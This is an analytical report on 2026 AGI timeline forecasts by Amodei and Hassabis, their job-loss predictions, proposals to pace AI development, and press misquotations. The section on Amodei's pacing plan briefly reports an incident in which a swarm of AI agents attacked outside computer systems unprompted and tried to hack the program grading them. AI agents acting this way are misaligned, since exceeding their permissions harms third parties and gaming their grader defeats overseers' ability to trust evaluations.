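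LeCun's broader claim is hard to test because what counts as a "language model" keeps changing. Developers now train the leading models on images as well as text, and then on millions of practice tasks. If one of these systems reaches human level, LeCun could say that it was no longer a language model, and he would still be right that text alone had not been enough.

Hassabis's view falls between LeCun's and Amodei's. He thinks today's methods need one or two breakthroughs added to them, while LeCun would replace them. At Stanford he said the one scientific surprise of the past 15 years had been how much a model could learn from language on the internet without acting in the world. He suggested that language may carry more information about the world than linguists thought, and that models may pick up a little more from the people who rate their answers, since those people live in the physical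 world.

*现代AI九成突破都来自我们！* (AI科技大本营, 2026) reports that Hassabis doubted in June whether models that improve themselves through text and code alone could reach AGI. He said this is why DeepMind puts so much effort into video models. He also connected it with his own 2007 research, which found that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed for memory, could no longer imagine new scenes either. He now describes human imagination as a physics simulator.

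LeCun and Hassabis both have a commercial interest in this argument, as Amodei has in the opposite one. LeCun is building a company on it, and Hassabis's employer, Google, owns YouTube, a vast collection of video to train on. A fair test would be whether a system trained on a great deal of video makes clearly better plans in the real world than one trained mostly on text. The exam results at least suggest that vision is still a weak point.

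### Robots

Hassabis counts working robots as part of AGI, so he warned at Davos that hardware "may limit how fast" self-improving systems can go. A model that writes software can test a change in seconds, but a robot learning to carry plates has to practice with real ones, and someone has to clean up when it drops them. Better robot arms also have to be manufactured, which takes longer than copying a better model onto thousands of computers, something a developer can do in an afternoon.

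Simulation is the usual way around this. A robot can practise in thousands of simulated kitchens at once without breaking real plates. The practice helps only if the simulated plates slip and shatter as real ones do, so progress in robotics depends partly on good world models. If DeepMind's video models learn enough physics to serve as simulators, that would reduce two of Hassabis's obstacles, world models and robotics.

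People disagree about what would count as success. Amodei's target doesn't require a body, while Hassabis's includes matching the physical skill of elite athletes, which most people can't do. A robot that can do housework would answer part of LeCun's complaint but fall far short of Hassabis's standard.

Evidence from late 2026 suggests robots still had a long way to go. Tao's October list of what AI did badly included tasks that depend on the real world, and the best models still made most of their mistakes on easy questions when they had to look at something. An office worker can ask a model to look at a picture again, but a robot on the stairs may not get a chance to correct its mistake. Google DeepMind could therefore meet the cognitive part of Hassabis's definition well before it has robots that meet the rest.

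## What did the timelines imply for jobs and for the pace of development?

At Davos, Amodei said that AI might be better than people at everything within one to two years, but he gave one to five years for half of entry-level white-collar jobs to disappear. He explained the difference by saying that employers adopt new technology slowly and workers adapt. Hassabis expected new jobs to make up for the lost ones for about five years. By late 2026, the United States had far fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, but it was unclear how much of the shortfall AI had caused. Both men said they would prefer slower progress than they expected, and later in the year both published plans that could slow it.

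### Amodei's one to five years

When Minton Beddoes reminded him of the jobs forecast, Amodei said, "One to five years as of six months ago, I would stick with that". He had made the forecast to Axios in May 2025, which gives a range of May 2026 to May 2030. Counting from July 2025, six months before Davos, would make both dates two months later.

According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Amodei himself said that the two forecasts "don't seem to line up" because there is a lag before AI replaces people and because the labour market adapts. He said that about 80% of people once farmed, and that when machines took over that work, people moved into factories and later into offices. But he feared that in one to five years AI would improve so fast that it would "overwhelm our ability to adapt".

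Adoption does lag behind what AI can do. A bank that could use AI in place of junior analysts still has to connect it to its records, satisfy its lawyers and learn when to trust it. But this lag explains only the late end of Amodei's range. At the early end, half of the jobs would disappear before AI was better than people at everything. That is also possible, since a model can do a junior analyst's work without being able to do a surgeon's, but the range then covers both very fast and fairly slow adoption.

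The farming comparison is less reassuring than it sounds. The move off the land in the United States took more than a century, so often the farmer's children went to the factory rather than the farmer. Workers also moved into jobs that machines couldn't do, and if AI is better at everything, no such jobs will be left. Economists answer this with the principle of comparative advantage. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because her time is worth more in court. Similarly, people would still have work as long as there wasn't enough computing power for AI to do everything, but that work might not pay enough to live on.

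### Did Hassabis expect the same thing later?

Hassabis expected the new jobs to be "even more valuable, perhaps more meaningful" than the lost ones. He thought AI might begin to affect internships and junior jobs during 2026, and said he could already feel a slowdown in hiring. He told students to become extremely good with AI tools, saying this might prepare them for a profession better than a traditional internship. After AGI, he said, "we would be in uncharted territory". He worried about whether existing institutions could share the new wealth fairly, and even more about where people would find meaning and purpose without their jobs.

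Amodei suggested that he might be "saying the same thing Demis is", apart from their different dates. Both did expect people to adapt for a while before a much bigger disruption. But Hassabis tied that disruption to AGI, while Amodei tied it to the speed of change, so they would disagree about the years before AGI even if they agreed on when it would arrive. For example, an AI that fell short of Hassabis's definition could still do most of a junior accountant's work. If it arrived in 2028, Hassabis would say AGI was still to come and expect new jobs to compensate, whereas Amodei would expect many junior office workers to be in trouble already.

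### What the labour data showed

In January there was little evidence to test the job forecasts against. Minton Beddoes said the studies she had seen attributed the rise in American unemployment to overhiring after the pandemic. Amodei agreed that AI had had no effect when he first made his forecast, but he now saw "just a little beginnings of it" in software. He could imagine Anthropic needing fewer junior staff, and later fewer mid-level staff. Neither man's company is a good guide to the wider economy, because AI companies use AI more than almost anyone else.

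In a much broader analysis published in November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if the pre-pandemic trend had continued, Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs*. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The two organizations attributed the gap to people never being hired, not to layoffs, and named AI as a possible cause.

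An employer can cut junior jobs without laying anyone off. Suppose 30% of a company's junior staff leave or are promoted each year. If the company replaces none of them, half of its junior jobs will be gone in two years. If it replaces half of them, the same decline takes a little over four years. Amodei's forecast could therefore come true with few layoffs, and most of the people hurt would be graduates who never got a first job.

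The dates suggest that AI was not the only cause of the decline. In April 2023 no AI system could do an office job on its own, so something else must have started it. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom are the obvious candidates. Over-hiring is a weaker explanation than it was in January, because a company that had merely hired too many people should cut back to the old trend, not far below it. But the old trend is only a guess about what would have happened without the pandemic. It comes from a period when borrowing was cheap, so it may have been too optimistic.

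Economists can better isolate AI's effect by comparing jobs that AI can do with jobs that it can't. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, did this with American payroll records. It found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed ones, even after accounting for shocks that hit whole companies. This is consistent with an effect from AI, although high interest rates may also have hurt exposed jobs such as programming more than others.

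Other studies from that year found little or no effect. Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) followed Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and ruled out average effects on pay or hours of more than about 1%. The Budget Lab at Yale found in October 2025 that the mix of American occupations was not changing much faster than it had during earlier waves of technology. These studies are good evidence about the effects of the chatbots of 2023 to 2025, but much weaker evidence about those of the agents of 2026.

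In November 2026, the economist Jason Furman wrote in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that the signs of productivity gains from AI were "debatable and not large". This is another reason to doubt that AI was doing the work of the missing employees, since output per worker should then have risen. But those 1.5 million people are only about 1% of American workers, so even if AI did all their work, the gain would be easy to miss in national figures.

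Students already seem to expect AI to take programming jobs. Undergraduate enrolment in American computer science programmes fell by more than 12% in the autumn of 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse figures that Business Standard reported. The fall doesn't show what employers have done, and it will make later hiring data harder to interpret, because when fewer programmers graduate around 2030, companies will hire fewer of them whether or not AI has taken the jobs.

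So far, the data fall far short of Amodei's forecast. The United States has well over 50 million white-collar jobs by most definitions. If only one in ten is entry-level, losing half of those would mean 2.5 million jobs, compared with a shortfall of 1.5 million at all levels and from all causes. But the forecast runs to 2030, and one would expect such a loss to begin with a slowdown in hiring.

Hassabis's forecast held up somewhat better. He had expected junior hiring to weaken in 2026, and total employment kept growing. But the new jobs since 2023 were outside white-collar work, and it is hard to know how many of them graduates would find more valuable or meaningful than the office jobs employers no longer offered.

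### "Well, you could just slow down"

Hassabis brought up the pace of development at Davos, saying it might be good to go slightly more slowly than even his own timelines, "so that we can get this right societally", but that this would need coordination. Amodei answered, "I prefer your timelines". When Amodei later asked why the world couldn't slow down to Hassabis's schedule, Minton Beddoes told him, "Well, you could just slow down".

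Amodei said he couldn't slow down because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and an enforceable agreement with them was very hard to make. He proposed that the US stop selling advanced chips to China. Chinese companies can't yet make enough good chips themselves, so without American ones they would fall behind, and American companies could then take more time. The race would be between him and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" that the two of them could work that out.

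Minton Beddoes said the American government wanted to sell chips to China to bind it into American supply chains. Amodei thought this might make sense for telecoms equipment, but he compared selling AI chips to selling North Korea nuclear weapons because Boeing had made the casings and would profit. He assumed that AI will soon be about as dangerous as nuclear weapons, but he needed to prove that. Someone who expects AI to be an ordinary technology for another ten years has no reason to accept the comparison.

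Wessner (2026) concludes in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that export controls on chips can delay China's progress but can't secure lasting American leadership. This does little to weaken Amodei's case at Davos, where he asked only for a delay. Anthropic has gone further, arguing that democracies should keep their lead in computing power.

America's lead over China in the models themselves is small. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which almost equalled the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that America's real advantage is that it has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, not that it is a few months ahead in research. As AI takes over more research, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments, so it could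 slow down for a while and still recover. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its chips when the United States can't. If five American companies split the country's chips evenly, each would have less than twice as much computing power as a single Chinese project.

China would also have to agree to any lasting deal. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. This is a problem for Amodei, who wants both to withhold chips from China and to gain its cooperation. Salib thinks the United States should use the threat of "throttling" to get a deal that binds both countries, which would make restrictions a bargaining tool as well as a way to stay ahead.

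### Hassabis's standards body

On 14 July 2026, Hassabis published a plan for the coordination he had wanted at Davos. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* called AGI "probably only a few short years away" and proposed an American standards body, funded by the industry, for the most capable models. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight.

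The body would set benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough would count as a frontier model, regardless of where it was made or whether the public could download it. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models up to 30 days before release. The body would test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it deceived people or tried to get around its safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before release in the United States, while models below the threshold would be exempt.

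In *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis told Axios that he hoped the watchdog would be working before the end of the year and that his talks with the Trump administration had gone well. The administration had recently used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established rules. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call".

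Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that Microsoft's chief executive, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk, among others, welcomed the idea. He also considers FINRA a doubtful model because in the first year after it gained the power to label brokerages as high-risk, it labelled none, although one consulting firm counted at least 13 that deserved it. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted a precise plan for making them mandatory. Kahn adds that a government could build a dangerous model for its own military and never submit it for testing, because it wouldn't need to sell the model in the United States.

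A review before release also does little to slow development, because the self-improvement loop can continue inside the company during testing. Only one clause in Hassabis's plan deals with this directly. It would let the body coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies "if deemed necessary", but he didn't say who would decide or what would count as necessary.

According to Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei all wanted independent testing and an American-led body but disagreed about the American government's role. Amodei favoured a government agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block unsafe models. Later that month, 1,224 employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier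 Lab Employee Open Letter*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it.

### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

By September, Amodei no longer thought that a slowdown had to wait for China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve their models. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was his alarm at an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems without being told to, and tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

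His plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. That didn't answer Minton Beddoes, though, because letting outsiders check a company's work doesn't slow its AI development.

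Amodei also said he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought there was now plenty to study, and that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. At Davos he had wished for a much longer delay. Moving from his timeline to Hassabis's would have added at least three years and probably about six.

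Amodei called for an AI slowdown on 12 September, a few days after a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic quit and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Altman and Musk quickly agreed with him, while President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger. Hassabis also supported the call, saying that the details needed work but the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

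In November, Amodei (2026) rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and outlined a law for the leading companies. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Unlike Hassabis's review, this wait would apply directly to the loop in which AI models help build their successors.

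The effect would be moderate. If a company produced a much stronger model every six months, and the wait delayed its successor by the full 60 to 90 days, the cycle would lengthen to eight or nine months, slowing progress by a quarter to a third. METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, so even with the delay they would improve 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast as in the earlier period. Amodei had said in September that progress would "still seem fast".

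### The charge of regulatory capture

In December, Axios's *AI leaders beg* reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture. The term means that companies bend regulation to serve themselves, for example by shaping rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. In July, Sacks had seen merit in Hassabis's proposal and preferred it to direct government regulation. Yet an industry-funded body is easier for the industry to capture than a government agency, so capture was probably not his only objection to Amodei's plan.

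Critics of the industry made a similar charge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He didn't want the industry to police itself. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the companies' request for an exemption from antitrust law "a ruse". Competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking that law, but an exemption could also protect agreements that have nothing to do with safety.

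In September, Amodei mentioned the accusation only as something Anthropic had put up with for supporting regulation. He answers it better in his November plan. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that obeying the new law should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company that wanted regulation for its own benefit would normally ask for the opposite on both points.

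The speed limit is harder to defend against the charge. Amodei proposed limiting how fast each company may improve, which would keep the companies roughly in their present order, and he did so while Anthropic was ahead. A ceiling on how capable any model may be would instead hold back the leader while its rivals caught up. He wrote in September that developers could do the necessary safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Companies are more likely to accept a slowdown on those terms, but Karpf objected that the company in front shouldn't set them.

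## Did press reports match what was said?

Reporters mostly got the dates right but often dropped the words that limited the forecasts. Two Fortune articles reported Amodei's forecast about half of entry-level white-collar jobs as a forecast about half of all white-collar jobs, which made it several times larger. One summary attributed Hassabis's closing remark to Amodei. Several reports presented the conversation as a clash, although the two men agreed about what would decide the pace of progress and both wanted more time. The dozen or so articles compared here show what kinds of mistakes reporters made, but they are too few to show how common those mistakes were.

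### "All software developers"

Kahn's 23 January article on the "clash" at Davos made Amodei's forecast sound more certain than it was. Kahn wrote that Amodei had told an audience that AI models would replace the work of all software developers within a year. In the World Economic Forum's transcript, Amodei says that models "might" be six to twelve months from doing "most, maybe all" of that work.

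Fortune's editor-in-chief, Shontell (2026), went further the same day in *CEOs at Davos were split on how bad the AI job wipeout*, reporting Amodei as saying that software engineers were six to twelve months from being obsolete. Her timeframe matches the transcript, but Amodei was talking about engineers' work, and he treats whether the engineers themselves become obsolete as a separate question.

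Storyboard18's *AI could take over most coding tasks within a year* (2026) made the opposite mistake and understated Amodei's forecast. It kept "most" and "may", but reduced the engineer's whole job to "coding tasks". That version is much easier to fulfil, because some of Anthropic's engineers had already stopped writing code by then.

### Half of which jobs?

Kahn also reported on 23 January that Amodei expected 50% of white-collar jobs to disappear within five years. The forecast was only about entry-level jobs. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), which first published it, wrote that AI could wipe out "half of all entry-level white-collar jobs". Minton Beddoes included "entry-level" when she put the forecast to Amodei at Davos, and he stood by it.

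Leaving out "entry-level" makes the forecast ten times larger if one white-collar job in ten is entry-level, and three times larger if one in three is.

Four days later, on 27 January, Fortune published two different versions of the forecast. In *At Davos, CEOs said AI isn’t coming for jobs as fast*, Kahn (2026) gave it as the loss of half of entry-level jobs in one to five years and added that Amodei had said the same at Davos. In *Country of geniuses in a data center*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote that Amodei had repeated a prediction that AI would eliminate "half of all white-collar jobs within five years".

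Kahn's corrected version may still be a little too strong. He wrote that Amodei, in his new essay, expected the jobs to be "eliminated", but Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that AI will "disrupt" them. A disrupted job may still exist. Amodei has not been consistent himself, since at Davos he accepted Minton Beddoes's wording that the jobs "could be gone".

The same newsletter contains a smaller error in Amodei's favour. Kahn wrote that Amodei had expected AI to write up to 90% of code by the end of 2025. In March 2025, Amodei had forecast that this would happen within three to six months, so by September at the latest.

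### Did Amodei say it somewhere else?

Amodei spoke at several events in Davos, so a reporter could have heard a stronger claim that isn't in the session's transcript. In *Anthropic CEO Sounds Alarm*, Harvey (2026) counted three interviews by 21 January.

One interview was with *The Wall Street Journal*, in front of an audience. It took place after the session, since Amodei mentions having just been on a panel with Hassabis. The transcript Ernest Chiang published in *Read With Me* contains neither of Fortune's stronger versions. In it, Amodei says "there are still things for the software engineers to do", and that they would have a job even if they did only 10% of the work. He adds, without giving a date, that this is "not going to last forever" and that whole careers may disappear.

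Another interview was with Bloomberg. Stellar Moments' *Dario Amodei on the Exponential That's About to Zoom Past Us* (2026), an unofficial summary, limits the jobs forecast to entry-level work and says Amodei placed it about four and a half years away. On stage he gave a range of one to five years. The summary isn't very reliable. It calls Anthropic's product Cowork "Coachwork", and it reports Amodei as saying that AI smarter than people at almost everything is "pretty likely" within five years but certain by the end of the 2020s, which is sooner. Still, it is some evidence that he kept the "entry-level" qualifier in that interview too.

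Fortune's versions are certainly wrong as accounts of the session. They probably don't match anything else Amodei said that week either, but he may have spoken more loosely in private or to CNBC (2026), which lists him among the people it interviewed in Davos on 21 January.

A mistake is by far the most likely explanation for the discrepancy in the jobs forecast, since Kahn himself restored "entry-level" within days. The claim about all developers is harder to judge, because someone who says "maybe all" on one stage could easily say "all" on another.

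### "Nowhere near" AGI

Kahn's first article also quotes Hassabis as saying that today's systems are "nowhere near" AGI. Neither transcript of the session contains the phrase. Kahn writes that Hassabis and LeCun made their points in "separate remarks", but he doesn't say where Hassabis made his. He then moves between the joint session and a later talk that Google sponsored. A reader could easily think Hassabis said "nowhere near" in reply to Amodei.

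Hassabis did use the phrase "nowhere near" that week, in his conversation with Kantrowitz. On stage with Amodei he sounded more hopeful and spoke of "remarkable progress". Few people who heard only "nowhere near" would guess that he gave AGI a 50% chance within about five years. Both statements can be true if the missing pieces are large but few, as Hassabis seems to think.

Kahn writes in his opening that both Hassabis and LeCun said large language models were "not a path to human-level intelligence". LeCun did say that, but Kahn reports further down that Hassabis thought today's methods might need only one or two more breakthroughs.

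### The wrong speaker and a misread number

Digital Watch published a summary of the session above its transcript, and the two differ on who made one remark. According to the summary, Amodei acknowledged that a longer timeline "would be better for the world". In both transcripts, Hassabis said those words. When Minton Beddoes suggested that everyone should hope for AI to take a little longer, Hassabis answered, "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world."

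This error does little harm to Amodei's position, because he had already said that he preferred Hassabis's timelines. It does more to obscure the position of Hassabis, who forecast later dates than Amodei and wanted still more time. When Amodei said he preferred the longer timelines, Hassabis answered that they "would be better for many reasons", a line that appears in Digital Watch's transcript but not in the Forum's.

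Two other mistakes in the summary matter more. It says that both men argued for restricting sales of advanced chips, but only Amodei did. Hassabis asked for international cooperation on minimum safety standards and didn't mention chip sales. The summary also says that AI's ability to build AI will decide whether AGI comes in "years rather than decades", but neither man was considering decades. Amodei's alternatives were "a few more years" or something even sooner, and the longest time Hassabis mentioned was ten years.

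Transcripts can be wrong too, and a journalist who relies on a faulty one may report the opposite of what was said. On the first signs of AI's effect on jobs, the Forum's transcript quotes Amodei as saying "I even see it within" Anthropic, while Digital Watch's quotes him as saying "I didn't see it". The Forum's version is almost certainly right, because he goes on to describe a time when Anthropic will need fewer junior staff, and The Decoder also reported that he was already seeing the effect there.

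Gardner (2026), writing in late February about Davos, misread a number from the *Journal* interview. Amodei had described a "nightmare" in which about 10 million people, mostly in Silicon Valley, form an economy cut off from everyone else's. He suggested that their economy might grow by 50% while overall growth was 10%. Gardner wrote that these people would enjoy half of the world's economic growth, but an economy of that size could grow by 50% in a year and still account for much less than half of the world's growth.

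| What the speaker said | What the report had | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: models "might" do "most, maybe all" of software engineers' work in 6–12 months | Kahn, 23 January: models would replace the work of all developers within a year | A possibility became a certainty, and "most" disappeared |
| The same | Shontell: engineers are 6–12 months from being obsolete | A claim about work became a claim about people |
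| The same | Storyboard18: AI may handle most coding tasks in 6–12 months | The whole job shrank to coding |
| Amodei: half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go in one to five years | Kahn, 23 January, and Quiroz-Gutierrez: half of white-collar jobs within five years | "Entry-level" and the early date disappeared |
| Hassabis: one or two ingredients may be missing | Kahn, 23 January: today's systems are "nowhere near" AGI | The phrase came from outside the session |
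| Hassabis: a longer wait "would be better for the world" | Digital Watch summary: Amodei said it | Wrong speaker |
| Amodei, to the *Journal*: a rich enclave might grow by 50% | Gardner: it would enjoy half of the world's growth | A growth rate became a share |

### A clash, two camps or a joint warning?

The reports also differed in how they portrayed the two men. Kahn described a "clash", and the two did disagree about how much AI still lacked. Kahn's article gave a fuller account of the abilities Hassabis thought were missing than Hassabis gave on stage, but it mentioned neither the self-improvement loop nor the wish for more time. When Minton Beddoes asked at the end of the session what would have changed in a year, Amodei answered that the biggest thing to watch was AI systems building AI systems, and Hassabis began his reply with "I agree on that". They had named the same evidence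 that would change their forecasts, so "clash" describes only part of their exchange.

Readers of a story about a clash can also easily forget that Amodei and Hassabis were forecasting different things. The Forum's podcast page defines AGI as the point when machines can do "pretty much everything better than humans", which is neither man's definition.

Other outlets described a fast camp and a slow camp. Infinity Compliance's *AGI timelines, AI chips, and a race no one can stop*, which appears to be a repost of an Indian business-news report, says the two laid out "starkly different views" on timelines, on geopolitical and societal risks, and on whether the AI race can or should be slowed. That is fair about timelines but misleading about most of the rest. Both men rejected the idea that disaster was likely, worried about companies and countries racing each other, and said that slower would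 be better, though they differed somewhat on how to slow down.

AiNews covered the disagreement better. It also called the session a debate, but reported that both speakers saw AI's ability to improve itself as the decisive variable. Its claim that the gap between their timelines was narrowing is harder to support. In Paris, the middle of Amodei's range was about three years before the date by which Hassabis gave AGI a 50% chance. At Davos, the gap was two and a half to three and a half years, depending on what Hassabis meant by the end of the decade.

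The joint warning appeared in Red Hot Cyber, a cybersecurity site, under a headline about the two chief executives sounding the alarm because "the world won't be ready!" The article opens almost exactly like the Indian report, including the phrase "starkly differing views", so nearly the same text introduced both a quarrel and a shared alarm. The headline has some basis, since Hassabis said that nowhere near enough work was going into preparing for AGI, and Amodei called the situation a crisis. But it leaves out their optimism. Hassabis, for example, considered technical safety "a very tractable problem if we have the time and space".

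Harvey led with Amodei's comparison of chip sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and admitted that this soundbite undersold the rest of what Amodei had said. On its own, the comparison sounds like a remark about beating China, but on stage with Hassabis, Amodei had used it partly to argue for slowing down.

Kahn's second article contrasted Amodei with other business leaders instead of Hassabis. Few of the executives Kahn met in Davos agreed with the jobs forecast, and he suggested that Amodei might have a skewed sense of how quickly ordinary companies can adopt AI. He pointed out that even at other software companies, AI was writing only 25% to 40% of the code. This is a reasonable criticism of the early end of Amodei's range, but it leaves out the lag that Amodei had described in the session. According to Stellar Moments, Amodei also told Bloomberg that AI could already do about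 ten times what companies could use it for, and that training their staff could take years. The Decoder's shorter report did mention the lag.

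## Do the two still disagree, and what do independent forecasters say?

By October 2026 Hassabis and Amodei disagreed much less about dates than they had at Davos, almost entirely because Hassabis had changed his forecast. He told *The Wall Street Journal* that AGI was two to three years away, or between late 2028 and late 2029. Amodei seems to have given no new date after February, so his latest range is still January 2027 to January 2028. Forecasters outside the AI companies mostly expected AGI later than either man did, though one of the best-known groups also shortened its timeline in 2026.

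### Hassabis's dates after Davos

In April, Hassabis said on 20VC, a venture capital podcast, that there was "a very good chance of it [AGI] being within the next five years", according to an unofficial transcript, *Demis Hassabis*. 20VC's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on Why AGI is Bigger than the Industrial Revolution* (2026) dates the episode to 7 April, so he meant by April 2031. Asked whether AGI was closer than he had thought, he answered, "Not really". When he and Shane Legg were starting DeepMind in 2010, they had concluded from Legg's extrapolations of computing power and algorithmic progress that AGI would take about 20 years. Hassabis said they were "pretty much on track".

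Hassabis named computing power as the main bottleneck, because researchers need it to test ideas as well as to train bigger models. His list of "big things missing" was much the same as in January. Later in the interview he put the chance that AGI still needed breakthroughs at about 50/50, perhaps meaning that ordinary development had an even chance of supplying what was missing. This was slightly more hopeful than his view in January, when he said AGI probably needed one or two more big breakthroughs, though his date had hardly moved.

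At Google's developer conference in May, Hassabis said that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity". Later that week, he told Axios that he still broadly expected AGI around 2030 but now saw 2029 as a possibility. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) gives two reasons for the shift: AI agents were becoming useful, and he was more confident that the industry had found the right technical path. He described what was happening inside the companies as "soft self-improvement", meaning that coding agents made engineers much more productive but AI systems were not yet improving on their own.

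He spoke at Stanford a few days after the conference, but the university didn't publish the conversation until 18 June. In the automatic transcript that McDowell published, he expects AGI in "20, 30 plus or minus a year", where "20, 30" is clearly a mishearing of "2030". He said that several things he had thought were further off had arrived and were coming together.

Some later reports changed the Stanford forecast. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news article, misquotes Hassabis as saying "three to five years", give or take a year. The writer may have subtracted 2026 from 2029 and 2031 to get three to five years, then kept the "plus or minus a year", which counts the uncertainty twice. The article also treats the Stanford remarks as a step forward two months after April, but he made them in the same week he spoke to Axios.

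In his July essay on regulation, Hassabis wrote that AGI was "probably only a few short years away". He gave no number there, but The AI Corner's *Demis Hassabis Says AGI Arrives in 2 to 5 Years* reports that he gave the news site Semafor that range at about the same time. The AI Corner is a marketing newsletter and a weak source. If it is right, in July he expected AGI between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

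On 5 August, Hassabis stepped down as CEO of Google DeepMind. He became its chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and told staff that he believed AGI was close, according to Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. His new job includes AGI strategy, so his forecasts are now more directly relevant to his work than when he also managed Google's models.

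The *Journal* published its profile in October. "It's soon," he said there, according to Kanchwala. "I'm updating nearer and nearer."

| Date (2026) | What Hassabis said | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January | Five to ten years | January 2031 to January 2036 |
| 20 January | Even odds by the end of the decade | 50% by the end of 2029 or 2030 |
| 7 April | "A very good chance" within five years | Probably by April 2031 |
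| May, to Axios | Around 2030, possibly 2029 | 2029 or 2030 |
| May, at Stanford | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029 to 2031 |
| 14 July | "A few short years" | No definite date |
| October | Two to three years | October 2028 to October 2029 |

He explained the last and largest of these changes the least. The Chinese article cites Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he also runs, as one basis for it. Isomorphic had raised $2.1 billion in May and planned to apply for its first human trial by the end of the year. That funding reflects investors' hopes for drugs, but it is almost no evidence of when a general system will arrive. InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026), a longer Ukrainian account of the interview, reports no technical argument for the new date either. The autumn's results in mathematics and software are an obvious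 possible reason, but that is a guess.

The October range is also surprisingly narrow, spanning one year compared with five in January. Hassabis had told his Stanford audience that some of his peers were "way too certain" and that there was "just huge uncertainty". If AGI still needs even one breakthrough, nobody can predict to within a year when it will come.

Hassabis may not hold the October view as firmly as the quotation suggests. In August, The AI Corner summarised a conversation between him and the computer scientist Wendy Hall. In it, he gave AGI a 50% chance by 2030 and still expected one or two breakthroughs as important as the Transformer. The newsletter gives no date for the conversation. If they spoke that summer, he either moved his date forward by a year or more within a few months or was again using two figures that don't quite match.

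### Amodei's dates

In the autumn, Amodei published two long essays on pacing AI development, but he does not appear to have publicly given a new date for Nobel-level AI. He wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, which suggests he had not moved his forecast later.

Reporters repeated Amodei's old forecasts. In late October, 程 listed him as expecting AGI between 2026 and 2027, without saying when he made the forecast. He gave those years in Paris in February 2025. Under a heading about others who "say similar things", Kanchwala repeated Amodei's January 2025 forecast that AI would surpass almost all humans at almost everything in two to three years. Counted from when he said it, that means January 2027 to January 2028, nearly two years earlier than the forecast Hassabis gave in the same words.

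An innocent explanation for his silence is that Anthropic was preparing to list its shares. Companies in that position usually discourage their executives from making public predictions, because investors can sue over misleading ones.

The passage of time alone should have lowered his confidence a little. If his 50/50 hunch in February was about Nobel-level AI arriving by February 2029, with the same chance each year, then ten months without it would lower the chance of its arriving by that date to about 39%. Evidence that AI was speeding up its own development would raise that chance again, possibly above 50%.

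### How much of the gap has closed?

Between January and October, the midpoint of Hassabis's range moved from July 2033 to April 2029, four years and three months earlier. The near end moved earlier by two years and three months, and the far end by six years and three months. The midpoint of Amodei's range is July 2027, so the gap between their midpoints shrank from six years to one year and nine months.

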